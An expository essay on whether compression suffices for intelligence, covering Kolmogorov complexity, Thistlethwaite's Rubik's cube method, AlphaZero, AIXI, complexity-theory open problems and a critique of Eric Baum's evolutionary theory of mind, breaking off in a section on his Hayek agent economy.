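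The reply works less well against pseudorandom functions, which are hard to predict for typical keys and random inputs, not just in a few carefully chosen cases. Encrypted internet traffic is also everyday data. To explain why a learner can succeed on photographs or English text, we need a property that these have and encrypted data lacks.

A short description doesn't guarantee that an efficient learner can predict the data. If a program encrypts a long English text with a 256-bit key, anyone with the key can turn either version into the other. The Kolmogorov complexities of the two versions therefore differ by at most a few thousand bits, even if the text fills a library. An efficient learner can predict much of the English, but if the encryption is secure, it can't predict the encrypted version any better than it could predict coin tosses.

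## If the rules are short and known, what is left to learn?

A learner may have the shortest description of a problem and still lack a way to solve it in the time available. The rules of Rubik's cube are known, so the learner has nothing left to compress, but it still needs a method for solving the cube from any of its 4.3 × 10^19 positions. In 1981 the mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite found a method that can solve any position by examining fewer than 1.8 million cases.

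### The cube in four stages

Most methods put the cube's pieces in place a few at a time. Thistlethwaite's method works on all the pieces at once and allows fewer kinds of turns at each stage. The web page *Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm* reproduces the instructions he sent out in July 1981. In stage 1, every face can make quarter turns and half turns. From stage 2 on, the top and bottom faces can make only half turns. The same limit applies to the front and back faces from stage 3 on, and to every face in stage 4. Each of the first three stages ends once the cube can be solved using only the turns allowed in the next stage.

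| Stage | What it sorts out | Cases | Most turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which edge pieces are flipped | 2,048 | 7 |
| 2 | How the corners are twisted, and where four of the edges are | 1,082,565 | 10 |
| 3 | Which groups of places the other edges and the corners occupy | 29,400 | 13 |
| 4 | Everything else | 663,552 | 15 |

In stage 1, Thistlethwaite calls an edge piece bad if returning it to its solved position takes an odd number of quarter turns of the top and bottom faces. Only quarter turns of those two faces can change an edge from bad to good or back, and each one changes four edges. The number of bad edges is therefore always even, so the twelve edges have 2^11, or 2,048, possible patterns of good and bad. Once all twelve are good, the method makes no more quarter turns of the top and bottom faces, so they stay good.

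Stage 2 considers only the twists of the corners, which have 3^7 = 2,187 possible patterns, and the places of four particular edges, which have 495. Positions that agree on both count as the same case, even if they differ in other ways. This groups the 2.1 × 10^16 positions still possible into 1,082,565 cases.

Every position of the cube combines one case from each of the four stages, so the numbers of cases multiply to 4.3 × 10^19 positions. But a computer can search one stage at a time, so it only has to go through the sum, which is 1,777,565 cases. At a billion cases a second, this takes less than two thousandths of a second, while going through all the positions would take 1,370 years. The saving, a factor of about 24 trillion, comes entirely from a regularity in how the turns affect the pieces.

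Solving in stages makes the solution longer. The four stages together can take 45 turns, or 52 with the simplified tables that Thistlethwaite printed for use by hand. The shortest solution never takes more than 20 turns, but proving this in 2010 took about 35 years of processor time, according to Demaine, Demaine and colleagues.

The regularity takes very few bits to state. Once somebody has thought of giving up quarter turns in three steps, there are only 729 ways to divide the six faces among the steps, so picking one takes fewer than ten bits, and a computer could try them all. But the rules don't suggest this idea, and a learner might easily miss its value. Thistlethwaite remarks that after stage 1 the cube doesn't look as though anything has been achieved. A learner that measured progress by counting stickers of the right colour would have no reason to prefer his method to random turning.

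### A perfect chess player that nobody can run

The perfect chess player that Shannon described is also a short program. It gives each finished game a value of 1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won, and works backwards. The value of an earlier position is the highest value that any legal move leads to if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. The rules of chess and this procedure fit on a few pages, so the program's Kolmogorov complexity is at most some tens of thousands of bits.

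Aaronson estimates that perfect play would take roughly 10^60 steps, or about 3 × 10^43 years at a billion steps a second. Nobody has found a way to divide chess into stages as Thistlethwaite divided the cube, and a theorem limits what any such discovery could achieve. Chess on an n × n board is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. This means it is as hard as any problem in EXP, and mathematicians have proved that some of those problems can't be solved in polynomial time. So no method can play perfectly on boards of every size in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

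Practical programs aim to play well instead. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. AlphaZero uses these outputs to search the most promising lines of play, which usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. It plays against itself, then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

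After about 44 million training games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

The finished network has tens of millions of weights, which take hundreds of millions of bits to store. But its Kolmogorov complexity is low if the training program is deterministic and draws its random numbers from a short seed, because running the program again would produce the same weights. By this measure, nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors added almost no information to the rules, though it did produce a fast way to judge a position. Two measures of structure, logical depth and epiplexity, are meant to account for this kind of gain.

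AlphaZero learned by fitting a network to data, as other learners do, and someone who thinks compression is enough could point this out. But the data didn't exist until AlphaZero had used computing time to play the games.

### Knowing the rules without their consequences

Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Aaronson points out that most formal accounts of knowledge make this assumption, though no human comes close to satisfying it. People can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win.

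One of his examples comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but they take much longer to find the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether they "know" the factors.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. A person can have a fast algorithm for multiplication without having one for factoring, which resolves the puzzle about 1,591. He applies the same idea to prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" briefly describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually print its digits. But nobody would call it a known prime, because there is no known algorithm that is guaranteed to find it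 efficiently.

Aaronson admits that his suggestion leaves some puzzles unsolved, including that a single question can belong to several families. Deciding whether a large number is composite is hard for people in general, but easy if the number ends in 0. Someone asked about 432,150 will answer at once if they notice the last digit. Having the algorithm for an easy family doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise a problem as belonging to it, and that recognition is a large part of exploiting structure.

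Computers can fail in this way even when a problem is extremely regular. Suppose we want to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. Written out as a logical formula, the problem has about a million variables and half a billion conditions, but a few lines of code can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Aaronson explains that standard solvers will still try one arrangement after another, and that researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on this problem. These solvers cannot use the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable.

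### Prediction and planning in AIXI

Prediction and planning are separate steps in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. To choose an action, it uses the universal prior's predictions to calculate the value V of its situation h, where h is everything it has done and seen so far:

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) × (r(e) + V(h, a, e)).

Here a is an action, e is an observation that might follow it, and r(e) is the reward that comes with e. P(e | h, a) is the probability the universal prior gives to e. The sum averages over possible observations, and the maximum selects the best action. The formula refers to itself because the value of an action depends on what the agent can do next. AIXI calculates this over a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action of the best plan.

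The universal prior enters only through P. If AIXI has seen enough of the cube to predict the result of every turn with certainty, each action has only one possible observation, and the average is trivial. But the maximum still runs over every sequence of turns. Checking every 20-turn sequence at a billion per second would take about 400 million years.

AIXI's definition assumes unlimited computing power, so the theory holds however much computation planning takes, but that amount matters to anyone who takes AIXI as evidence that intelligence consists of compression. Even with perfect predictions, planning would take just as much computation as before, unless the agent also found something like Thistlethwaite's stages.

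### Would a perfect compressor make planning easy?

If P equals NP, a learner could quickly find the shortest fast program that fits its data, and could also quickly find a plan whenever a proposed plan is easy to check. Erik Demaine, Sarah Eisenstat and Mikhail Rudoy proved in 2017 that finding the shortest solution to a Rubik's Cube is NP-complete when the cube can have any number of layers, so a fast method for NP problems would find those solutions too.

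Mathematical proofs are another example, since a short set of axioms determines every theorem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson explains that trying every text of 1,000 binary symbols would take longer than the stars will last, but that if P equals NP, a computer could find any proof of reasonable length in a reasonable time.

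Suppose instead that only compression were easy. Goldberg and colleagues list as a central open problem whether a fast algorithm for K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within t steps, would also give fast algorithms for NP. They ask this in two forms:

- If a fast algorithm computes K^t exactly, can every NP problem be solved quickly?
- If a fast algorithm estimates K^t to within about log n bits for strings of length n, can every NP problem be solved quickly on typical inputs?

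Researchers would normally answer yes by finding a reduction. For example, a reduction might turn a school's timetabling problem into a long string that a short, fast program can produce only if a workable timetable exists. Anyone who could measure the string's compressibility would then know whether such a timetable exists, and could find it by fixing one lesson at a time and repeating the measurement. Goldberg and colleagues write that a positive answer would show that compression underlies efficient planning and decision-making as well as prediction.

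That would support the view that compression is enough, but the compressor would have to be powerful enough to solve every timetabling problem, and most complexity theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can. The result wouldn't apply to compressors that work well on some kinds of data but miss short descriptions in others.

A negative answer would favour the opposing view, because a learner could then measure compressibility and predict any sequence from a short, fast source, yet still fail to find plans that it could easily check. A strict negative answer is very unlikely soon, though, because it would require a proof that K^t is easy to compute while some NP problem is hard. Such a proof would settle P versus NP and break cryptography. In practice, researchers can hope to show that certain kinds of reduction don't exist.

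Finding the exact smallest circuit that fits a set of labelled examples is NP-hard. There is also evidence that related problems are hard. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) showed that finding the smallest circuit for a complete table of outputs is NP-hard if the circuits can look up answers in a shared random table.

Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved that several such problems are NP-hard under two assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. One of these problems is a version of PAC learning in which the hypothesis can take any form. Under the same assumptions, they proved that this hardness can't be shown by a stricter kind of reduction that translates solutions as well as questions, turning a timetable into a short description and vice versa. If those assumptions hold, compression and planning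 are linked in difficulty, but a good compression wouldn't directly contain a good plan.

Many practical problems may not depend on the answer. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls arguing in 2022 that computing was heading towards most of the benefits of P = NP without the loss of cryptography. He did not expect AI models to be proving new theorems within five years, as they now do. Apart from breaking codes, he writes, "We are running out of examples" of real problems that still need P = NP.

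Fortnow also predicts that the new algorithms for 3-SAT, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, will never beat a method called conflict-driven clause learning in practice. Whenever this method reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. The method has no comparable worst-case guarantee, and it fails on the pigeonhole problem. But contradictions in formulas from engineering often involve only a few variables, so each new condition can save a lot of searching.

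### Putting a time limit on the description

Defenders of compression can object that this counts too many programs as descriptions. If we count only programs that answer within a time limit, the exhaustive cube solver and the perfect chess player no longer qualify. The shortest program that does qualify is by definition a practical solver. A learner that found it would already be able to use it, so using a description would no longer be a separate task.

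For the cube, this works well. A learner could look for a program of at most 1,000 bits that solves 13,956 random scrambles within the time limit. A computer can easily check whether a series of turns solves a scramble, so nobody would have to supply the solutions. By the Occam theorem, any program that passed would solve at least 95% of new scrambles, with 99% confidence.

The time limit also determines which regularities the learner has to find. If the program can examine 10^20 positions, exhaustive search works, and a learner that prefers the shortest program doesn't need to find any more regularities. If the program can examine only two million, exhaustive search fails on most scrambles, but a search in Thistlethwaite's four stages still succeeds. If the program can only look up each turn, it may need a table of more than twenty billion gigabytes.

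But the objection changes the task. K^t is defined for a string that the learner already has, and the goal is to print that string. Here the learner has no solutions to print and needs a program whose output passes a test, without knowing that output in advance. Whether a fast algorithm for K^t would help with this is the open problem that Goldberg and colleagues describe. The objection defines a useful description, but it doesn't show that a learner able to compress its data could find one.

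Chess is harder still, because no quick test can confirm that a move is the best one. A time-limited search for a good chess program can only compare candidates with one another, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. A program that beats every other candidate tried may still be far from perfect.

AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, shows how much computation it takes to combine the two tasks in general. It plans by searching over programs instead of sequences of actions. It considers every program of at most l bits that chooses an action within t steps, and follows the one with the best provable result. This takes about t × 2^l steps for each action. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 times as long as running the chosen program.

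## What does Eric Baum argue?

People often solve new problems within seconds, even though a blind search through 1,000-bit programs could never finish. Eric Baum argues that natural selection did most of the search over billions of years and that every person inherits the result. Baum trained as a physicist and later worked on machine learning at the NEC Research Institute. He set out the theory in *What is Thought?* and developed it in several later papers.

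Those papers define understanding a domain as being able to produce programs quickly for new problems in it. In *Relevance Based Planning*, Baum gives the example of a Rube Goldberg machine, a cartoon contraption that performs a simple task through a long chain of events. Someone seeing the picture for the first time can tell in a few minutes whether the machine would work. They imagine each event causing the next and ignore anything off the chain, such as a faucet that no event reaches. In Baum's terms, they exploit two regularities of the world, causality and the geometry of three-dimensional space. *Cognitive Maps Are Generative Programs* (Kryven, Wyeth and colleagues, 2025) explores a similar hypothesis, that people can plan with little computation because they represent the world as predictably structured.

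### The argument in eight steps

Baum's argument is spread over the book and the papers. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. The mind is a computer program, and thinking is the running of that program.
2. The world has a compact underlying structure.
3. A compact hypothesis that fits enough labelled examples will probably label new examples correctly.
4. Similarly, a program that is compact enough for the many problems it solves must exploit structure that those problems share, so it will also solve most new problems of the same kind.
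5. A program can be that compact only by reusing code, so it must consist of modules that each compute something meaningful.
6. Finding such a program is extremely hard, both for programmers and for automatic methods.
7. Natural selection tested enough creatures to find one, and the genome stores it.
8. People therefore learn quickly because inherited modules and biases steer them towards the few possibilities that matter, and their intelligence is not general.

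Only the statement about labelled examples, known as the Occam theorem, has been proved. In a 2004 summary of the book, Baum wrote that he had "extrapolated" such results to a "conjecture" about programs that act in the world. He stated the conjecture more precisely in 2007, writing that if a compact enough program solves enough problems from some source, it could only have been found because the problems have a simple underlying structure that the program exploits. Baum calls such programs Occam programs.

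### How far the theorem reaches

The Occam theorem applies to programs that solve problems, such as random scrambles of Rubik's cube, as well as to hypotheses that label examples. The problems must come independently from a single source, and it must be quick to check whether a program has solved each one within a time limit. Baum estimates that the human genome holds about 80 million bits of program. If a program of that length solved about 1.1 billion problems, we could be 99% confident that it would fail on at most 5% of new ones.

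Natural selection doesn't meet these conditions. A creature's problems aren't independent, because what it does today affects what it faces tomorrow, and its descendants may live in a different climate among different predators. The theorem also requires one program to solve all the problems, but each person's ancestors solved theirs with different genomes, and a human isn't expected to solve the problems a fish faces.

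Baum treats the whole lineage as the learner. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes his argument that the genes that survive from the distant past are those of creatures that kept evolving solutions to new conditions. Baum therefore expects evolution to have produced mechanisms that are good at finding further solutions. This is reasonable, but a proof would have to specify how future conditions resemble past ones.

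A bigger gap is that the theorem limits how often a program fails, regardless of how the program works. A program can solve many problems without exploiting any structure, either by storing the answers or by trying every possibility. Compactness rules out stored answers, since a table of a billion unrelated answers won't fit into 80 million bits, but it doesn't rule out exhaustive search. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, describes a very short program that eventually does as well as any rival on any test whose answers are quick to check. It tries one algorithm after another and uses the best so far. If the rival is l bits long, this takes on the order of 2^l steps, and Smith argues that on standard assumptions no universal program can avoid such a slowdown in the worst case.

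The conjecture therefore needs a time limit, which Baum presumably intends when he writes of a program "behaving effectively in the world". With a strict enough limit, much of the conjecture becomes true by definition. Exploiting structure means using some regularity of the problems, and a program must do this if it is too short to contain the answers and too fast to have tried every possibility.

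In one of Baum's examples, a few lines of code can judge a huge number of chess positions accurately. The code consists of alpha-beta pruning, a formula for evaluating positions and a rule for searching further when a position is unsettled. Baum attributes its accuracy to Occam's razor, because the code is so concise. But a program without the pruning would be even shorter and would play just as well with unlimited time, so the pruning is worth its extra lines only because time is limited.

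The theorem also doesn't support Baum's claim that each module of a compact program captures a real concept. The program for a pseudorandom function with a secret key is compact, fast and always right, and it reuses code by applying the same generator for every bit of the input. But neither the generator nor the key corresponds to a concept in any ordinary sense. Aarre Laakso, who reviewed Baum's book in 2004, complained that Baum never properly analyses what a module is. Baum sometimes suggests that each module has its own small region of the brain, whereas most people who think the mind is modular mean only that it has separable functions.

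### Compactness as a symptom

Baum treats exploiting structure and compact description as connected. His one-sentence summary of the book, which Palermo quotes, is that semantics (meaning) "is equivalent to capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world". In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum proposes that understanding arises through Occam's razor, in both thought and evolution. He also helped supervise Schaul's master's thesis, *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver* (2005), which starts from the idea that understanding means exploiting underlying structure, and then uses Occam's razor to look for compact code that does so.

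Some details favour the stronger reading. Baum's book discusses Occam's razor in chapters 4 and 6 and devotes chapter 8 to exploiting structure. He also writes in the later paper that "All generalization ultimately derives from exploiting underlying structure". He therefore treats exploiting structure as the cause of success on new problems.

These statements are consistent if compactness is evidence of exploitation, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Baum infers exploitation from a compact program's success on many problems. The hard part is then finding the program. His word "found" matters because the keyed function, for example, has a compact and fast program that no efficient learner could find from examples.

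The book sometimes makes a simpler claim, that compressing enough data into a small enough representation captures real meaning about the world. Laakso objected that WinZip compresses files and nobody thinks it understands them. Baum could answer that WinZip compresses too narrow a range of data by too little, but Laakso saw no reason to believe that a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better would understand anything either. This is a good objection to a claim about compressing data. It is weaker against the 2007 version, in which the program has to solve problems, because WinZip can't solve problems such as playing chess.

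### Why nobody can write the program by hand

Baum gives several reasons for thinking that programmers cannot write an Occam program for the mind. The most theoretical is that finding one is NP-hard "in any interesting hypothesis space". He also cites Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, an early program that could hold a conversation about a small world of toy blocks. It seemed exceptionally well made, but within a few years Winograd gave up on the approach and co-wrote a book explaining why nobody could craft a program that understands.

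Baum adds that the mind appears to contain many ingenious modules, each of which would take at least a doctoral thesis to work out. Introspection doesn't reveal how they work. Baum thinks people know their own mental modules in the way they know Microsoft Word. They know why they open it and what they expect it to do, but they know little about its code.

Baum's argument from NP-hardness is weaker than his argument from experience. His phrase "any interesting hypothesis space" is too broad, because weighted votes are easy to fit. Hirahara's 2022 theorem is about general programs, but it applies only to finding programs fairly close to the shortest.

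Another problem with the argument is that it would apply to natural selection too. If finding a good genome were as hard as the worst NP-hard problems appear to be, even 10^44 creatures would hardly help, because exhaustive search with that many trials can only cover programs of up to about 145 bits. Since natural selection did produce minds, the problem it solved must have been far easier than the worst case, and programmers might be able to exploit whatever made it easier. Baum's own project relied on something like this, with people choosing the concepts, which they can name by introspection, and an automatic search writing the modules.

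Baum was equally pessimistic about purely automatic methods. He called direct attempts to simulate evolution hopeless, because no computer could repeat so many lives and their interactions with the world. He thought other automatic methods could add new knowledge too easily and would memorise examples instead of generalising. Neural networks have since shown that automatic methods can generalise. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that networks learn algorithm-like structures that nobody wrote for them. But many of these networks learn from human writing, which is the product of minds that natural selection had already shaped.

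### Could natural selection have searched enough?

In chapter 5 of the book, Baum compares the size of the search with the number of creatures that have lived. In the passage that Palermo quotes, an exhaustive search for a 100-bit program has to go through 10^33 programs. That figure is too high, since there are only about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. Baum very roughly estimates that evolution ran through 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings. That many trials could cover every program of up to about 115 bits, but his estimate for the genome is nearly 700,000 times as long, far too long for evolution to have found it by exhaustive search.

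He then supposes that some algorithm could find the best n-bit program after testing only n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, n^4 is 4.1 × 10^31, which Baum gives as about 10^32. With 10^35 creatures, natural selection could have tested that many.

This algorithm is hypothetical. If it could always find the best program, and each look took a reasonable time, it would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Palermo suggests that hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, might be fast enough if it only has to find a good program. This is probably the best reading of Baum, but it makes n^4 a guess about how fast hill climbing is.

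The length of the program is also uncertain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, but most of it has no known function. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, redoes a calculation from Baum's book with newer numbers. The genome has about 23,300 genes, each describing a protein of roughly 300 amino acids. With 20 kinds of amino acid, each protein takes 1,297 bits to specify. Doubling the total to allow for gene regulation gives about 60 million bits. With 30,000 genes, the same calculation would give 78 million, close to Baum's 80 million.

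Baum also noticed that many different proteins can do the same job. In one experiment, about one in 10^11 random chains of 80 amino acids could bind to ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. If the same fraction of random chains could do any given protein's job, 37 bits would be enough to specify each protein, and the whole genome would come to only 1.7 million bits. Baum got a figure more than four times as large, which Smith attributes to an arithmetic mistake. Smith admits that applying one experiment's result to every protein is a dramatic extrapolation.

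The table shows how many possibilities a search would have to examine for each estimate of the program's length, if the number grew as the fourth, fifth or sixth power of that length.

| Length n in bits | n^4 | n^5 | n^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million (proteins counted by function) | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^31 | 2.4 × 10^37 |
| 80 million (Baum's main estimate) | 4.1 × 10^31 | 3.3 × 10^39 | 2.6 × 10^47 |
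| 6 billion (the whole genome) | 1.3 × 10^39 | 7.8 × 10^48 | 4.7 × 10^58 |

For 80 million bits, 10^35 creatures are enough for a search that grows as n^4 but too few by a factor of more than 30,000 for one that grows as n^5. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum cited Smith and raised the number of creatures to 10^44, which is enough for n^5 but not for n^6. Smith's range was 2.8 × 10^42 to 3.6 × 10^44 for all life that has ever existed on Earth, not counting viruses. The book's figure of 10^35 may count something narrower, since it refers to the search that led to human beings.

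None of these figures measures the number of substantially different programs, because most creatures are close copies of their parents. Palermo also questions the comparison because Baum's search looks for the program that best reproduces a fixed set of data, whereas evolution has no fixed data and perhaps no single best organism. For example, there are about 10^16 ants, and they may be as fit as humans.

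The arithmetic therefore rules out exhaustive search, but not a much faster method. To support his theory, Baum also needs a reason to think natural selection works like such a method.

### Mutations that do something useful

Baum's reason is that evolution became better at searching. Hill climbing performs some credit assignment because it tests each small change while the rest of the organism stays the same, as with the lock whose lamps show when one block of the key is right. Natural selection then produced larger units for mutation to vary. The gene *ey*, for example, effectively means "build an eye here". A single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings in place of its balancing organs, or an extra pair of legs in place of its antennae. Evolution could therefore test longer legs, a shell or a bigger brain instead of random changes to DNA letters, most of which would achieve nothing.

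The development of a limb shows how compact coding makes this possible. If an engineer specified the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, any change to the bones would need a matching change to each of the others. In an embryo, the muscle cells attach to whatever bones are there, the nerves grow towards the muscles, and the blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. If a mutation changes a bone, everything else adapts. Baum concludes that conciseness makes the genome easier to search as well as better at generalising.

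Ordinary computer code rarely behaves like this. In *Program Representation for General Intelligence*, Looks and Goertzel note that programs with almost the same text can behave very differently, and that clever searches through programs are sometimes no better than random sampling. They recommend writing programs in ways that tend to give similar texts similar behaviour. Compactness alone doesn't meet this further requirement. Almost any change might break the shortest possible program for a task, in which case natural selection could hardly have improved it step by step. The embryo's code is valuable because its parts adjust to one another, even if it is longer than it could be.

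Gregory Chaitin, a founder of Kolmogorov complexity theory, later tried to formalize such ideas mathematically. According to Quanta Magazine, his 2012 book describes evolution as a random walk through software space, in which mutations don't follow an ordinary random distribution.

### Is the genome the right place to count?

Baum counts the bits in the genome because he regards it as the mind's source code and the brain as the compiled program. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* objects that DNA is useless without something to interpret it. The interpreter, which includes the way proteins fold, may be more complex than the DNA.

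The reply there is that an interpreter can't create useful design information from nothing. The video game Minecraft generates a landscape from a short number called a seed, but finding a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would require trying about 2^100 seeds. The Occam theorem supports this reply, because it depends only on how many programs are possible. However complex the chemistry is, 80 million bits can distinguish at most 2^80,000,000 genomes, and the laws of chemistry were fixed before natural selection began.

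A harder objection to answer is that people learn most of what they know after birth. Smith estimates that an adult stores around 10^10 bits in memory, more than a hundred times Baum's figure for the genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning. This learning is lost when they die, while natural selection changes the balance of traits only slightly. By this measure, learning within a lifetime does far more than evolution.

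Baum replies that such learning is fast only because the genome has already excluded most of the possibilities. He thinks a child can learn a new word quickly because the genes have supplied most of the module that the word refers to, and the child only has to attach a label. *Preface to a proposal for a new mode of inquiry* offers similar evidence. Children never make certain grammatical errors in any language, and babies share expectations that their own experience is too short to justify.

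Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language. Baum presented the view that people are specifically evolved to learn language as the consensus among linguists, and Laakso answered that it is "emphatically not". In 2007, theorists described an idealised learner that considers every possible computation as a hypothesis and can identify a language from example sentences alone. This shows that the sentences contain enough information, but because the learner has unlimited computing time, it doesn't show that a child could extract that information in a few years without inherited help.

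Baum thinks the differences between human and ape minds come largely from culture rather than genes, because language allowed people to pass on useful modules and build on them for thousands of years. For example, someone who learns to solve Rubik's cube from a friend doesn't have to repeat the search for a method. This is a large concession, because if much of the search took place in human culture, neither the 80 million bits in the genome nor the number of creatures measures how much searching was done.

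Smith tried to isolate the part of the genome that makes people more intelligent than other animals. He took 2% of the total, based on the similarity between human and chimpanzee DNA, and arrived at 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on how much of the gene-processing machinery he included. These figures leave out everything the two species share, which includes most of the modules if Baum is right, so they don't measure the length of a whole mind.

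### One general method or many special ones?

If people learn quickly because they inherit ways to exploit particular regularities, they should do badly where those regularities are missing. Baum accepts this and denies that human intelligence is general. His main example is language. A 40-year-old can learn to ride a bicycle or go to medical school, but can't pick up a language as effortlessly as a child can. Groups of children whose parents speak a pidgin, a makeshift mixture of languages, turn it into a full language, but groups of adults don't. Since other kinds of learning continue into middle age, Baum infers that language learning depends on a special-purpose ability.

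Smith takes the opposite view, that the brain works much like his universal program, trying out algorithms and keeping the best. He notes that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that children go through the same stages of development in the same order. People also take a long time to discover a method but can then use it quickly, as we would expect if the brain were searching through algorithms.

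Smith concedes that no single piece of this evidence is very convincing. Test scores could also be correlated because many separate modules share a blood supply or the same kind of neurons. The time the search would take is a more serious problem. Smith estimates that the brain performs at most 4 × 10^17 basic operations per second, and at that rate 2^100 steps would take about 100,000 years. A brain that searched through algorithms would therefore need guidance to find a 100-bit method in a lifetime. In Baum's account, inherited biases provide that guidance.

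*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts "evolved modularity", a group of theories that includes Baum's, with the view that the brain relies mainly on general learning. According to the article, the second view is more popular in computational neuroscience. *General intelligence* illustrates the breadth of human learning by comparing people with bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Baum could reply that hives and dams are both solid objects in three-dimensional space, so the same inherited modules would help with either.

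Part of this disagreement is about the word "general". Baum denies that people have a method that works on every kind of problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems give him good reason to. His opponents mean that people can learn a very wide range of things they actually encounter. Both can be right, but they still disagree about whether a single mechanism produces that range, which affects how to try to build an intelligent program. Baum concluded that "weak methods", which use little knowledge of the problem, may not be enough to reproduce human abilities.

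Recent AI systems are evidence against that conclusion, since gradient descent is a weak method in this sense, yet it has produced programs that write fluent prose and prove theorems. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that some existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. This unevenness would be easier to explain if a general training method had produced many special ways of exploiting structure, each of which works only where a particular regularity holds.

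## Did the programs Baum built learn to exploit structure?

The programs clearly learned to exploit structure on one puzzle. Baum and Igor Durdanovic's system, Hayek, learned to copy stacks of coloured blocks many times taller than the other learning methods they tried could copy. On Rubik's cube, Hayek got about halfway to a solution and then stopped improving. How much of the structure Hayek learned without help is less clear, because its designers chose the language its programs were written in and, in its best runs, also gave it a function for measuring progress.

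### An economy of small programs

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe Hayek as a collection of small programs, which they call agents, each with its own sum of money. The name comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices can coordinate people without any central planner. The system tackles a problem through a series of auctions:

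1. Each agent tries its program on a copy of the current position and returns a number, which serves as an estimate of what the new position is worth. The agent bids that number, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
3. The new winner carries out its actions on the real position.
4. It collects any reward for solving the problem, plus the winning bid in the next auction.

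Hayek assigns credit to its agents through auctions. Suppose a solved problem pays 10. Agent A wins the first auction with a bid of 2. B wins the second and pays A 6, and C wins the third, pays B 9 and solves the problem. A makes a profit of 4, B of 3 and C of 1. Only C receives the reward, but A and B also profit because each left a position that another agent would pay more for. An agent that paid 6 and left a position that sold for only 1 would lose 5.

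Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give each copy starting capital and take a share of its profits, usually a tenth. Hayek deletes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital. It also charges a small tax for each instruction an agent executes, which favours fast programs.

Two rules are meant to keep the credit accurate. The first conserves money, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under the second, one agent at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act on it, sell it or collect the reward. If agents make only profitable trades under these rules, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total that the world pays out. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* described an earlier version in which new agents could enter only if they had a higher expected value than their direct competitors.

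John Holland's classifier systems, which inspired Hayek, lacked these protections. Many of their rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could profit from being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces the line from Holland through Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added the conservation of money, to Baum, who enforced property rights more strictly. It also reports a later proof that, with a different auction, such a market has an equilibrium that produces the best overall behaviour. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise treats good overall decisions as the equilibrium of many agents, each pursuing its own profit. But a market at equilibrium can only use the agents it already has, and Hayek has to find useful ones by mutation.

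### Copying a stack of blocks

The main experiment used a version of Blocks World, an old test problem in AI. Stack 0 is a template of n coloured blocks, and three other stacks hold another n blocks with the same mixture of colours. The learner can move the top block of any of those three stacks to another of them. It has to copy the template onto stack 1 and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward of n for a correct copy and nothing for partial progress.

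With three colours and 200 blocks, there are about 2.7 × 10^95 possible templates, so no learner could memorise the answers. Hayek began with random code and tiny problems, and the problems grew as it succeeded. Its agents could check a block's colour, pick a block up, put one down and declare the job done. They could also use arithmetic, conditions and loops. In the most successful runs, they also had NumCorrect, a function that counts how many blocks at the bottom of stack 1 already match the template.

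| Method | NumCorrect supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|
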